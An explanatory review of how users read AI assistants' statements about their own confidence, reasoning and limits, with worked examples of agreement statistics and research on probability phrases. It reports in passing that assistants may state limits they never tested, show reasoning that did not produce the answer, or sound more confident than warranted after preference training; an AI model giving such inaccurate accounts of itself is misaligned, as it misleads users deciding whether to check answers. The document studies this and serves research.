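# How users interpret AI assistants' self-reports of confidence, reasoning and limits

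## What assistants say about themselves, and what it means to read them alike

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Along with an answer, users often see self-reports, which are statements about how likely the answer is to be right, how the assistant arrived at it, or what the assistant cannot do. Self-reports can appear in the reply or in the interface around it, and users can draw on them when deciding whether to check an answer. Because one assistant can give millions of people much the same phrases, it is worth asking whether those people interpret the phrases the same way and whether what they understand is true of the assistant. These are separate questions, since people can agree on what a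 phrase means and all be wrong about the assistant.

If a user asks when a museum closes and the assistant replies, "I'm fairly sure it closes at six," the words "I'm fairly sure" are a self-report of confidence. They are also a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. If a user asks which of two phone contracts costs less over two years, the assistant may show steps above its answer, such as multiplying each monthly fee by 24, adding the price of the handset and comparing the totals. Those steps are a self-report of reasoning. If a user pastes a link to a spreadsheet and the assistant replies, "I can't access that file," the reply is a self-report about limits.

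A user's reading of an assistant's statement about itself is what the user takes it to mean, including any probability the user attaches to it. A named group, such as the nurses on one ward, has a shared reading of a statement if most members read it the same way.

### Where self-reports come from

These statements look much alike on the screen but have quite different origins. An assistant usually generates "I'm fairly sure" the same way it generates "it closes at six". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. This procedure doesn't require the software to check a confidence score before it prints "fairly". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model producing an estimate and its wording together and a separate method estimating the uncertainty first, with the words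 only communicating it.

Software can calculate a separate confidence score and print a label such as "High confidence" or "85%" beside the assistant's reply. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, drew up several such designs for a chatbot that answers a question about a medicine. One had a high/low label, one a percentage, and one a symbol that opened to show more detail. Another had no label, but the reply itself included "reliable sources agree" or "I can't confirm this information". A user who sees only that wording can't tell whether it is based on a score or the model simply generated it.

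Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Some products show it in full, and others show a summary, which a second model may write. In both cases the user is reading generated text, which does not necessarily record the computation that determined the answer. In the phone example, the multiplication may have determined which contract came out cheaper, or the model might have given the same answer whatever the steps contained. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or step helped produce the answer.

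Statements about limits arise in more varied ways. An assistant may say "I can't access that file" after its software tries to open the link and receives an error, which the model turns into a sentence. But the model can also generate the same sentence without any attempt, because similar sentences follow similar requests in its training data. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) treats refusals as a separate type of reply, distinct from genuine responses and hallucinations (plausible but false output). Some statements are fixed disclaimers, such as a line under the chat box warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Company staff write the disclaimer once and it appears under every reply, so it gives no information about any particular reply.

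### Internal and stated confidence

A user who reads "I'm fairly sure" may suppose that the model has put an internal number into words. Researchers do extract numbers from language models, in several ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a token score, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of their product, about 0.71. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. For short answers, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026)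 describes another method, in which researchers ask the same question many times and check how often the answers conflict.

Users do not normally see any of these measures of internal confidence. They see the assistant's words, which express its stated confidence, and interpret those for themselves. Steyvers and colleagues give a toy example of how much a user's interpretation can differ from the model's internal confidence. The model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its chosen answer and generates an explanation. A person who reads the explanation puts the probability that the answer is right at 0.95.

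A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence partly because the training text influences how it hedges, just as it influences the rest of its wording. Ulmer and colleagues point out that newspapers, books and online comments differ a good deal in how often they use confidence words and percentages. Later in training, developers adjust the model towards replies that people rate highly, and the evidence Ulmer and colleagues review suggests that people rate plain statements above hedged ones. The model may therefore hedge less after this stage even if its answers are no more likely to be right.

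Internal probabilities have problems too. A model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens rather than to facts, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" compete for probability even when both correctly answer a question about someone's birth. Kim and Kang also show that the token score of a fixed answer changes with the text before it, so a single "internal probability" is something of a simplification.

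Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced it inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to researchers. They found a signal that forms just after the answer, before any request for a rating, and holds information the token probabilities lack. They read this as a sign of genuine self-evaluation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) contain information about accuracy, but that its stated confidence fails to reflect it. The two papers do not quite contradict each other, since a signal can drive stated confidence and still be a poor guide to accuracy.

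The word "faithful" can mislead here, because some researchers use it for wording whose decisiveness matches internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores a single sentence as one minus the gap between the two, so a sentence that people read as 0.9 certain scores 0.7 if the internal confidence is 0.6. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to each step of reasoning text. Faithfulness in this sense does not show whether a step helped to produce the answer. It also differs from calibration, which is the match between a stated or perceived probability and how often the claims carrying it are true. Wording can match an internal confidence of 0.9 exactly when only 60 percent of the answers are right.

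### Agreement, intention and accuracy

Asking whether people "understand" a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" combines three questions: whether readers agree with one another about what it means, whether they read it as its speaker or designer meant it, and whether their reading matches the facts.

People usually have something in mind when they speak, and a listener can ask what it was. Intention is harder to establish for generated text. Ulmer and colleagues observe that a model that produces falsehoods in a confident tone resembles an uncooperative human speaker, but without any intent to deceive. The company behind a model does have intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the firm's formal framework for model behaviour, and in the October 2025 edition OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of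 errors. This aim does not specify what probability "fairly sure" stands for. The designers of an interface label may well have chosen a probability, for instance by having the software print "High" whenever a score passes 0.9. But if only 70 percent of answers that score above 0.9 are right, users can read the label exactly as the designers meant it and still be wrong.

Different self-reports have to be checked against different facts. For "I can't access that file", what matters is whether the assistant can open the file, and for a displayed chain of steps, whether the steps contributed to the answer. For "I'm fairly sure", it is how often the assistant is right across many answers when it says this. One answer is weak evidence, since a claim with a 70 percent chance of being right will still be wrong fairly often.

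Agreement is how similarly different people read a statement at one time. Suppose an assistant attaches "I'm fairly sure" to many answers, and 70 percent of them are right. Five colleagues each say what chance of being right the phrase conveys to them. The invented numbers below show four possible results.

| Agreement | Accuracy | The five readings (percent) | Group average | Average distance of a reader from 70 |
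|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 | 1.2 |
| High | Low | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 90 | 20 |
| Low | High, for the average only | 40, 55, 70, 90, 95 | 70 | 18 |
| Low | Low | 20, 30, 45, 60, 95 | 50 | 30 |

Readers who agree on what a phrase means have not necessarily understood it. A measure of agreement alone cannot distinguish five people who all answer "about 90" from a group who all answer "about 70". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds this concern into a formula. It treats confidence as a distribution instead of a single number. Its measure of error grows as the distribution's centre moves further from where it should be, and as the distribution clusters more tightly around that centre.

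The group with scattered readings has an accurate average only because its members' errors cancel out. Individually, they are off by 18 points, almost as much as the readers who agree on 90, who are off by 20. If every reader were within 5 points of the correct figure, 70, no two of them could be more than 10 points apart. So readers who are all accurate must also roughly agree, but readers can agree and still all be wrong.

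If an assistant says "I'm fairly sure" about right and wrong answers alike, even the group that agrees on 70 cannot tell which answers to check, although these readers are well calibrated. Discrimination is how well confidence, stated or perceived, separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Agreement and convergence

Each row of the table shows readings at a single point in time. Convergence is an increase in agreement over time or with experience, so detecting it takes at least two measurements. The colleagues might start with readings anywhere from 40 to 95, talk about the assistant for a few months, and all end up near 90. They would then have converged, but their average would have moved from the right value to a wrong one. A group can also agree closely without having converged, because its members already shared a sense of "fairly sure" from ordinary English.

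How often answers with the phrase are right can also change. If the company replaces the model and those answers are now right 88 percent of the time, colleagues who still take the phrase to mean 90 percent become more accurate without having learned anything.

### Trust and reliance

Knowing how a person interprets an assistant's self-report is not enough to tell us what they will do. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that draws on work with autopilots, process control and similar systems, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which with an assistant means acting on the answer, not saying that one trusts it. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances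 allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. A traveller who speaks no Hungarian may rely on an assistant's translation even without much trust in it.

The distinction affects what researchers can claim to have measured. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments meant to measure trust. One counted how often people went along with the machine's prediction, and the other used a questionnaire. By Lee and See's definitions, only the questionnaire measured trust. The paper also discusses weight of advice, a behavioural measure of how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advice. Someone who guesses a price of 100, sees an estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5.

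More reliance is not necessarily better. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A person who follows every answer from a very accurate assistant will do well, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance because the person is only complying. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) makes the related point that a high or low trust score on a questionnaire cannot establish good judgment alone.

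Trust can therefore be consistent without being reliable. It is consistent when different users trust the same statement to the same degree, whether or not the trust is deserved, as may well be true of the five colleagues who settled near 90. It is reliable when it rises and falls with how often the statement is true. Testing whether the colleagues' trust is reliable would require changing how often "I'm fairly sure" accompanies a correct answer and seeing whether their trust changes accordingly.

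## How agreement among readers is measured

To compare people's interpretations, researchers have to ask for them, and the form of the question affects the answer. A user who sees "I'm fairly sure" during a task may not put a number on it until a researcher asks for one.

### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to show people a phrase and ask what chance, in percent, it conveys to them. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, used a picture version of this task with 250 people, 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants saw a ten-by-ten grid of grey squares and a phrase describing their chance of drawing an orange one, then coloured in as many squares as fitted the phrase. In each language, between 45 and 54 percent of the answers ended in 0 or 5, compared with the 20 percent expected if people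 used all final digits equally. Rounding can make readers look more alike than they are, as when people who lean towards 78 and 83 both answer 80. It can also make them look less alike, as when 77 becomes 75 and 78 becomes 80. A single number also doesn't show how vague the phrase is to the person answering.

The same participants also saw 19 grids, from 5 to 95 percent orange, and described each one by picking the best phrase from a list or typing their own. When asked to draw "almost no chance", people typically coloured very few squares, but they also chose that phrase for grids with more orange. Drawing probably brings out a clear example of what a phrase means, while choosing shows the range of percentages people will use it for. A user reading an assistant's reply is closer to the drawing task, while a designer labelling a score is closer to the choosing task.

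Another weakness of choosing from a list is that two people can pick different phrases that mean the same thing to both. When Rakotondravony and colleagues prepared their materials, three translators per language worked on 18 English expressions, and the three Mandarin translators all agreed on only one. Native speakers suggested that several of the Mandarin expressions were interchangeable, so the translators may have differed more in taste than in understanding.

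People can also rank phrases from weakest to strongest. They don't have to give numbers, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the phrases are. If one reader takes "I'm fairly sure" to mean 95 percent and "I think" to mean 85, and another takes them to mean 55 and 45, their rankings are identical. Researchers can also ask for the lowest and highest chance that a phrase could honestly describe. This range captures some of the vagueness that a single number leaves out, but it doesn't show which part of the range a person would act on. Wide ranges also overlap easily. For example, "50 to 100" overlaps with the answers of almost everyone who takes the phrase as at all encouraging.

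Numbers do not suit every self-report. For "I can't access that file", a researcher might offer readers four meanings to choose from: the assistant tried to open the file and failed, it has no means of opening files, a company rule forbids it, or the sentence is a stock phrase. The answers are easy to count, but the list leaves out any meaning the researcher didn't think of, and readers with no opinion still pick something, so some of their answers will match by chance.

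Instead of asking readers what a self-report means, researchers can watch what people do after seeing one, such as whether they check the answer. But behaviour depends on much more than how people interpret the self-report. Two users may both take a phrase to mean 80 percent, and only the one who is about to book a flight will check. Silence is especially hard to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It labelled 63 percent of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79 percent of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users presumably believed a wrong answer, while others may have spotted the mistake and left, and a log can look the same in both cases.

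### Spread, averages and the commonest answer

There are several ways to summarise how far readers agree, and the choice of method can completely change the conclusion. The invented figures in the table below show the chance of being right, in percent, that each phrase conveys to four readers.

| Phrase | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Reader D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm fairly sure" | 95 | 90 | 60 | 55 | 75 |
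| "I think" | 85 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| "It could be" | 75 | 70 | 40 | 35 | 55 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 65 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 45 |

The simplest measure is the range, the gap between the highest and lowest answers to one phrase. For "I'm fairly sure" the range is 40 points, from 55 to 95. The standard deviation uses every answer. To calculate it, researchers square each reader's distance from the average, add the squares, divide by the number of readers minus one, and take the square root. In this example the distances are 20, 15, −15 and −20, the squares add up to 1,250, and the standard deviation is about 20 points. Researchers who worry about a few odd answers often prefer the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers.

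A and B read the phrase as near-certainty and C and D read it as little better than a coin toss, so the average of 75 is at least 15 points from everyone's reading. The standard deviation shows that they disagree, but evenly scattered readings could produce the same value, so seeing the two groups requires a plot or a list of the answers. Real readings can split like this. When the Mandarin speakers in Rakotondravony and colleagues' experiment drew their language's version of "implausible", the answers had two peaks, and the middle half of them spanned 91 points.

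For multiple-choice answers, a natural measure of agreement is the share of people who choose the most common option. Suppose the four readers had each ticked one of four bands, each 25 points wide. A and B would have put "I'm fairly sure" in the top band and C and D in the band below, so the most common answer would have a share of 50 percent. That share is no evidence of agreement, because if four people guess at random among four bands, the fullest band will hold 53 percent of them on average. This average is higher than the 25 percent chance that a guesser picks any particular band, because the fullest band is identified only after the answers are in. With 100 random guessers, the expected share of the fullest band falls to about 30 percent.

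The intraclass correlation covers all the phrases at once. It compares how much the phrases differ from one another with how much the readers do, using variances (squared standard deviations). In one version,

absolute agreement = phrase variance / (phrase variance + reader variance + leftover variance).

The consistency version leaves the reader variance out of the denominator. In the table, the phrase averages have a variance of 167 and the readers' averages a variance of 417. The leftover variance is zero because every reader's estimate falls by exactly 10 points from one phrase to the next. Absolute agreement is 167/584, or 0.29, while consistency is 1.00. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the different versions side by side and treating a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value as a sign of systematic bias.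 Someone who gave only the consistency value would be reporting perfect agreement among readers whose estimates differ by up to 40 points. Consistency is the right measure of whether readers order the phrases alike, and absolute agreement is the right measure of whether they would attach the same chance to them.

Both versions also depend on which phrases the researcher includes. Adding "certainly" and "almost no chance" to the list would raise the phrase variance, and therefore the absolute-agreement value, even if the four people still disagreed just as much about "I'm fairly sure".

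### Correcting for chance

When two people sort items into categories, they will match on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Beyond kappa* defines it, the expected agreement is the share of matches that would occur if each person kept their own habits in using the categories but the two sets of judgments were unrelated. Writing P for the observed agreement and C for the expected agreement,

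kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two people each judge 90 percent of an assistant's replies to be confident. By chance, they would both say "confident" on 81 percent of the replies and both say "not confident" on 1 percent, so C, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. If they agree on 90 percent of the replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

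Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can handle any number of readers, missing answers, and numbers as well as categories. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For percentages, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference between two answers. In the invented table, this averages 833 for two answers to the same phrase and 933 for two answers taken from anywhere in the table. Alpha is therefore 1 − 833/933, or 0.11, which means that answers to the same phrase are only slightly closer together than answers taken from anywhere in the table.

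Agreement can look excellent but be poor once corrected for chance. Before they classified failures, Potts and Sudhof had each conversation labelled for 50 kinds of assistant behaviour. For the label that marks when the assistant asks for feedback, raw agreement rounded to 1.00, but kappa was 0.09. For the hedging label, raw agreement was 0.92 and kappa was 0.57.

A made-up example shows how the feedback figures can arise. Suppose two annotators each label 22 of 10,000 conversations as containing a request for feedback, but only 2 conversations get the label from both. They disagree on 40 conversations and agree on 9,960, including 9,958 that neither labeled. Agreement is 0.9960, which rounds to 1.00, but chance alone would produce 0.9956, so kappa is only 0.09. Kappa is low because when one annotator applies the label, the other usually doesn't.

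If both annotators used the hedging label equally often, an agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.57 imply that each marked a hedge in roughly one conversation in ten. When one of them marked a hedge, the other did so about six times in ten, which is well above chance but much lower than "92 percent agreement" suggests.

Statisticians often call this a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to very common outcomes and to raters who differ considerably in how often they use a category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through a case where observed agreement is high but kappa is negative, while an alternative index, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement. Whether kappa estimates chance agreement properly is also disputed. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the statistician Gwet's objection that the overall rates at which raters use the categories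 are the wrong basis for that estimate.

For rare self-reports, the low kappa seems more useful than the high raw agreement, because two people can agree on thousands of replies without a hedge and still fail to recognise one when it appears. But when kappa depends on a handful of cases, a few different labels can change it substantially. If the invented annotators had shared 6 of their 22 conversations instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.27, while agreement would still have rounded to 1.00. It is safer to report raw agreement, kappa and the number of positive cases together.

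Potts and Sudhof report agreement between two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which labelled the conversations. The two researchers each reviewed 100 conversations while drawing up their categories, and supervised the models, but they did not ask the users what they had understood. The kappa of 0.57 therefore measures how similarly the two models detect hedges, and ordinary users could agree more or less. The models' agreement also varied with the kind of judgment. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the assistant stated a limit to its knowledge, 0.46 for whether it showed false confidence, and 0.35 for whether a hedge was appropriate.

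In the same project, kappa was 0.62 when the models judged from the full transcript whether a conversation had failed, and 0.84 when they saw only a short summary of the labels already applied to it. This rise doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate, because two raters who work from the same summary have less to disagree about. Potts and Sudhof used the summaries because they wanted to find broad patterns, and they prioritized high agreement for that purpose.

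### Cultural consensus theory

Unlike kappa and alpha, which only measure how much people agree, cultural consensus theory also offers an account of why they agree. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often ask people questions without knowing the right answers themselves. The method treats a questionnaire as an exam with a missing answer key, and uses the pattern of who agrees with whom to estimate both the key and each person's score. A questionnaire about assistants could list 30 self-reports, with four possible meanings for each.

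The model assumes that everyone shares the same answer key, that people answer independently of one another, and that each person's probability of knowing the answer, called their competence, is the same for every question. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among the L options with equal probability.

Suppose two readers have competences D₁ and D₂. With probability D₁D₂ they both know the answer, and so they match. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. Their overall match rate, m, is

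m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L,

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = (Lm − 1)/(L − 1).

This is the formula for kappa with chance agreement fixed at 1/L. If two readers give the same answer to 70 percent of the questions and each question has four options, the product of their competences is (4 × 0.7 − 1)/3, or 0.6. Both readers could have a competence of about 0.77, or one could be perfect and the other at 0.6, so a third reader is needed to work out each one's competence. If the three pairs have products of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With more than three readers, there are more pairs than unknowns, and the method finds the competences that best fit all the match rates.

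The model then gives more weight to the more competent people when it estimates the answer key. Romney and colleagues give the example of a true-or-false question and two informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.2. Including lucky guesses, the informants will be right 90 and 60 percent of the time. If the stronger informant answers "true" and the weaker answers "false", the probability that the correct answer is "true" is 0.86.

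To see whether this works, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge test of 40 true-or-false questions and ran the model without the answer key. Competences estimated from the matches alone had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the key, and the model recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It wrongly classified as true the statement that Burton is the last name of the star of *Spartacus*, because most of the students had marked it true.

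Competence in this theory thus means knowing the group's answer, which may or may not be the true one. If nearly all users believe that "I can't access that file" means the assistant tried and failed, those who share the belief will score as highly competent. An engineer who knows that a model can produce the sentence without trying will get a low score. (When a consensus does point to the truth is a separate matter, for a later section.)

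The estimates are meaningful only if the group has a single answer key, so the theory includes a test for one. The researcher runs a factor analysis, which finds the few underlying patterns, or factors, that best explain the match rates. If there is one key, a single factor should explain most of the match rates. That factor is how much of the key each person knows, and everyone should have a positive score on it. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor several times the size of the second. For the students, the sizes were 13.95 and 2.71.

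Data that Weller had collected in a Guatemalan city show both outcomes. She asked residents to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed a hot or a cold medicine. For contagion, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variance and the second 8 percent, and the average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first. The 12 informants with positive scores also failed the test when analysed separately, which counted against there being two groups with opposite beliefs. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared belief about which diseases needed which medicine.

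When a shared answer key exists, a few informants are enough to recover it. If their average competence is 0.7, nine informants give at least a 95 percent chance of settling a true-or-false question correctly at 99 percent confidence. If it is 0.5, 23 are needed. These figures apply to recovering the group's answer. Estimating what share of all users hold a particular reading would still require a representative sample.

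These assumptions are hard to meet when people interpret self-reports. Colleagues who have talked about the assistant do not answer independently. People who don't know what a statement means may not guess evenly among the options. If most of them tick the most reassuring one, they will match more often than 1/L of the time, and the model's estimates of their knowledge will be too high. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of a version based on covariance, which such guessing habits do not affect.

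According to *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide to the method, the formal model also takes only categorical answers, but an informal version gets similar information with fewer assumptions. For percentages, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a model that allows for several groups, each with its own answer key. A person's private judgment is their group's answer plus an error, which is larger when the question is harder or the person less competent. The person then reports that judgment in their own style, perhaps favouring the ends of the scale or shifting every answer upwards.

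In the invented table, readers C and D may give lower percentages than A and B because they hear less confidence in the phrases. Or all four may hear the same thing and differ only in reporting style, with C and D using high numbers sparingly. The percentages fit both explanations about equally well. Asking the readers which answers they would check before acting might help separate the two, since a habit with numbers should not affect that choice.

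### An application to opinion on responsible AI

At least one large study has applied the theory to AI, though it covers opinion about the technology rather than how people interpret self-reports. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used an online poll of 2,105 American adults from September 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The poll had 62 items with four-point answers, on matters such as the risks and benefits of AI and whom to trust with setting standards for it. Their version of the model infers the number of groups from the data.

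The study found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. (The paper puts the largest at 55.3 percent of the sample, but the counts give 57.8 percent.) The groups differed most on the automation of manufacturing jobs. On a scale from 0, the most negative answer, to 1, the most positive, their shared values were 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94. An average over the whole sample would have hidden these differences. All but the smallest group were strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in AI decisions. Age, gender and place of residence were weak predictors of group membership.

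The results for the two smallest groups call for some caution. On the five items that Gürkan and Suchow list as the most divisive within their questions, one group's values all lie between 0.01 and 0.04 and the other's between 0.89 and 0.97. Shared and very firm opinions would produce these values, but so would people ticking the same end of the scale for every item. The model has parameters for such habits, but it may not have removed their effect completely. A more basic worry is that Romney and colleagues intended their theory for shared beliefs and warned against using it on personal preferences, and whether it is "responsible" to automate a factory is at least partly a preference. The theory is probably better suited to studying what a hedge means in ordinary English.

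### Testing for convergence

To test whether readers' interpretations converge, a study should follow the same readers over time, because a single survey measures only how much they agree at that point. Comparing new users with experienced ones on the same day can mislead, because people who give up on an assistant may have read it differently from those who stay. If five new users read a phrase as meaning 40, 55, 70, 90 and 95 percent and the two lowest stop using the assistant, the remaining three will agree more closely even though nobody has changed their mind. If a study can't follow the same readers, it can compare groups matched on characteristics that might affect their readings, such as age, first language and earlier experience with assistants.

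The phrases, the response scale and the method of asking need to stay the same throughout. Asking readers to turn phrases into numbers at the start and numbers into phrases at the end could by itself produce a change, because the two directions gave different results in Rakotondravony and colleagues' experiments. If possible, the model behind the assistant should stay the same too.

Researchers also need to know test–retest reliability, which is how consistent a person's answers are when they are asked the same question again and nothing relevant has changed. Medical researchers routinely check this in patient questionnaires. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that the US drug regulator's guidance names the time between measurements as a key consideration. Reliability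 matters here because random variation in each person's answers increases the spread across readers. Suppose people's settled readings have a standard deviation of 17 points, and each person's answers vary randomly around their settled reading with a standard deviation of 10. The observed standard deviation will be about 20. If people answer more carefully the second time and the random variation falls to 5, the observed figure drops to about 18, although no one's settled reading has changed.

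A comparison group helps show how much of a rise in agreement comes from seeing the phrases in use. The researcher randomly assigns people to use either an assistant that attaches confidence phrases to its answers or the same assistant with the phrases removed, and asks both groups before and after how they interpret the phrases. Suppose the standard deviation of their answers falls from 20 to 12 among those who saw the phrases and from 20 to 17 among the rest. Three points of the first group's eight-point fall would then have come from repeated questioning or general experience, and only the other five could count as convergence through seeing the phrases. If participants work together and are likely to discuss the assistant, the researcher should assign whole teams to the same condition, since colleagues will influence each other's readings.

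The spread is not enough by itself, because two groups of readers can each agree more among themselves while moving further apart, and all the readers can converge on a wrong figure. Researchers therefore need to keep each reader's figure and record how often the assistant's answers containing each phrase were right. The study also needs to be fairly large. With 50 readers whose figures follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 20 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so comparing two separate groups of that size could easily miss a real but modest convergence.

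## How readers turn confidence words into probabilities

Researchers began asking people what probability "likely" conveys decades before AI assistants existed, so most of the evidence concerns words that one person addresses to another. It is reasonable to assume that people interpret the same words in much the same way when an assistant produces them, but this is still an assumption.

### What people take the words to mean

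In March 1951, an official American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who had worked on the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, a disagreement they had not noticed when they went over the text together.

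Rakotondravony and colleagues plot a separate survey of 23 intelligence officers, which they credit to Kent. Each officer assigned probabilities to phrases common in intelligence reports, and their numbers varied too. Both groups were small, but their members wrote or read such phrases for a living.

A much larger survey suggests that people outside intelligence work also disagree about what these words mean. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 native Dutch speakers about 29 phrases, most of them common in Dutch news headlines. Participants read sentences such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked" and moved a slider to the chance they thought the sentence conveyed. Answers ran from about 40 to 95 percent for the Dutch word for "probable", from 5 to 55 for "sometimes", and from 70 to 100 for "almost always".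 Answers fell within about 15 points of one another only for the most extreme words, such as "never" and "certain".

Willems and colleagues' sample was far from representative, since they recruited through Twitter and the mailing lists of statistical societies, and most participants were highly educated. They suspect that a more mixed group would have varied even more. The average answers of the 226 participants who were statisticians or regularly did statistical analyses never differed by more than four points from those of the other 655. The statisticians also disagreed widely among themselves, so working with probabilities doesn't seem to make people agree on the words for them.

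"Possible" is especially hard to interpret. In 1990 Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which uses their results as a benchmark, reports that they found broad agreement between populations on most words, but that answers for "possible" clustered near zero and near 50 percent. Willems and colleagues attribute the split to some people taking the word literally, to cover anything from 0 to 100 percent, and others associating it with rare events, as in "barely possible". Kent had described much the same two usages in 1964. A literal reader who has to give one number may well choose 50 only because it is the middle of the scale, and that answer would hardly be an estimate. The benchmark average for "possible" is about 37, which is not close to either group. The Dutch answers differed somewhat,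 with a single peak at 50 and a spread from 20 to 70.

The probabilities people give to opposite words don't add up to 100 percent either. The Dutch averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were 75 and 16 percent, a total of 91. On those figures, an assistant that calls an answer "unlikely to be wrong" conveys an 84 percent chance that it is right, while "likely to be right" conveys 75 percent. The mismatch is larger for "certain" and "uncertain". People put "certain" close to 100 percent, but "uncertain" mostly between 20 and 50, about where they put "maybe". So when an assistant calls a claim uncertain, most readers won't take it to mean that the claim is very likely false.

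### Stable averages and scattered readers

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, describe "population-level agreement" about what these words mean, citing the Dutch survey as part of the evidence. Willems and colleagues, who ran that survey, concluded that people's interpretations vary too much for a table converting the words into numbers. Both descriptions fit the data, because group averages can be similar even when the individuals within each group differ.

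The averages vary little between studies. Ten of the Dutch phrases had appeared in a 1992 study, and for nine of them the new average was within three points of the old one. The Dutch averages of 75 for "likely" and 16 for "unlikely" are also close to the 72 and 18 that Lichtenstein and Newman reported for the English words in 1967. Willems and colleagues cite Budescu and Wallsten's 1985 finding that each person tends to rank the phrases consistently, and work by Bryant and Norman which suggests that people's interpretations are stable over time.

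Large groups should give steady averages, however much their members differ. Suppose people's readings of a phrase have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 881 readings then has a standard error of 15/√881, or about half a point, so a second survey of the same population would give almost the same average. But if the readings follow a bell curve, about a third of people are still more than 15 points from the average.

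Belem and colleagues gave 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what chance Sonia had in mind. Participants answered in steps of five and saw each of 14 phrases twice. Their most common answers put the phrases in the same order as earlier studies had, but individuals often chose different numbers. A participant's answer matched that of a randomly chosen participant only 17.6 percent of the time, and always giving the group's most common answer would have matched 27.6 percent of the time. Exact matching is a strict standard, since 75 and 80 count as different answers. A typical participant's average for a phrase was about 9 points from the group's average.

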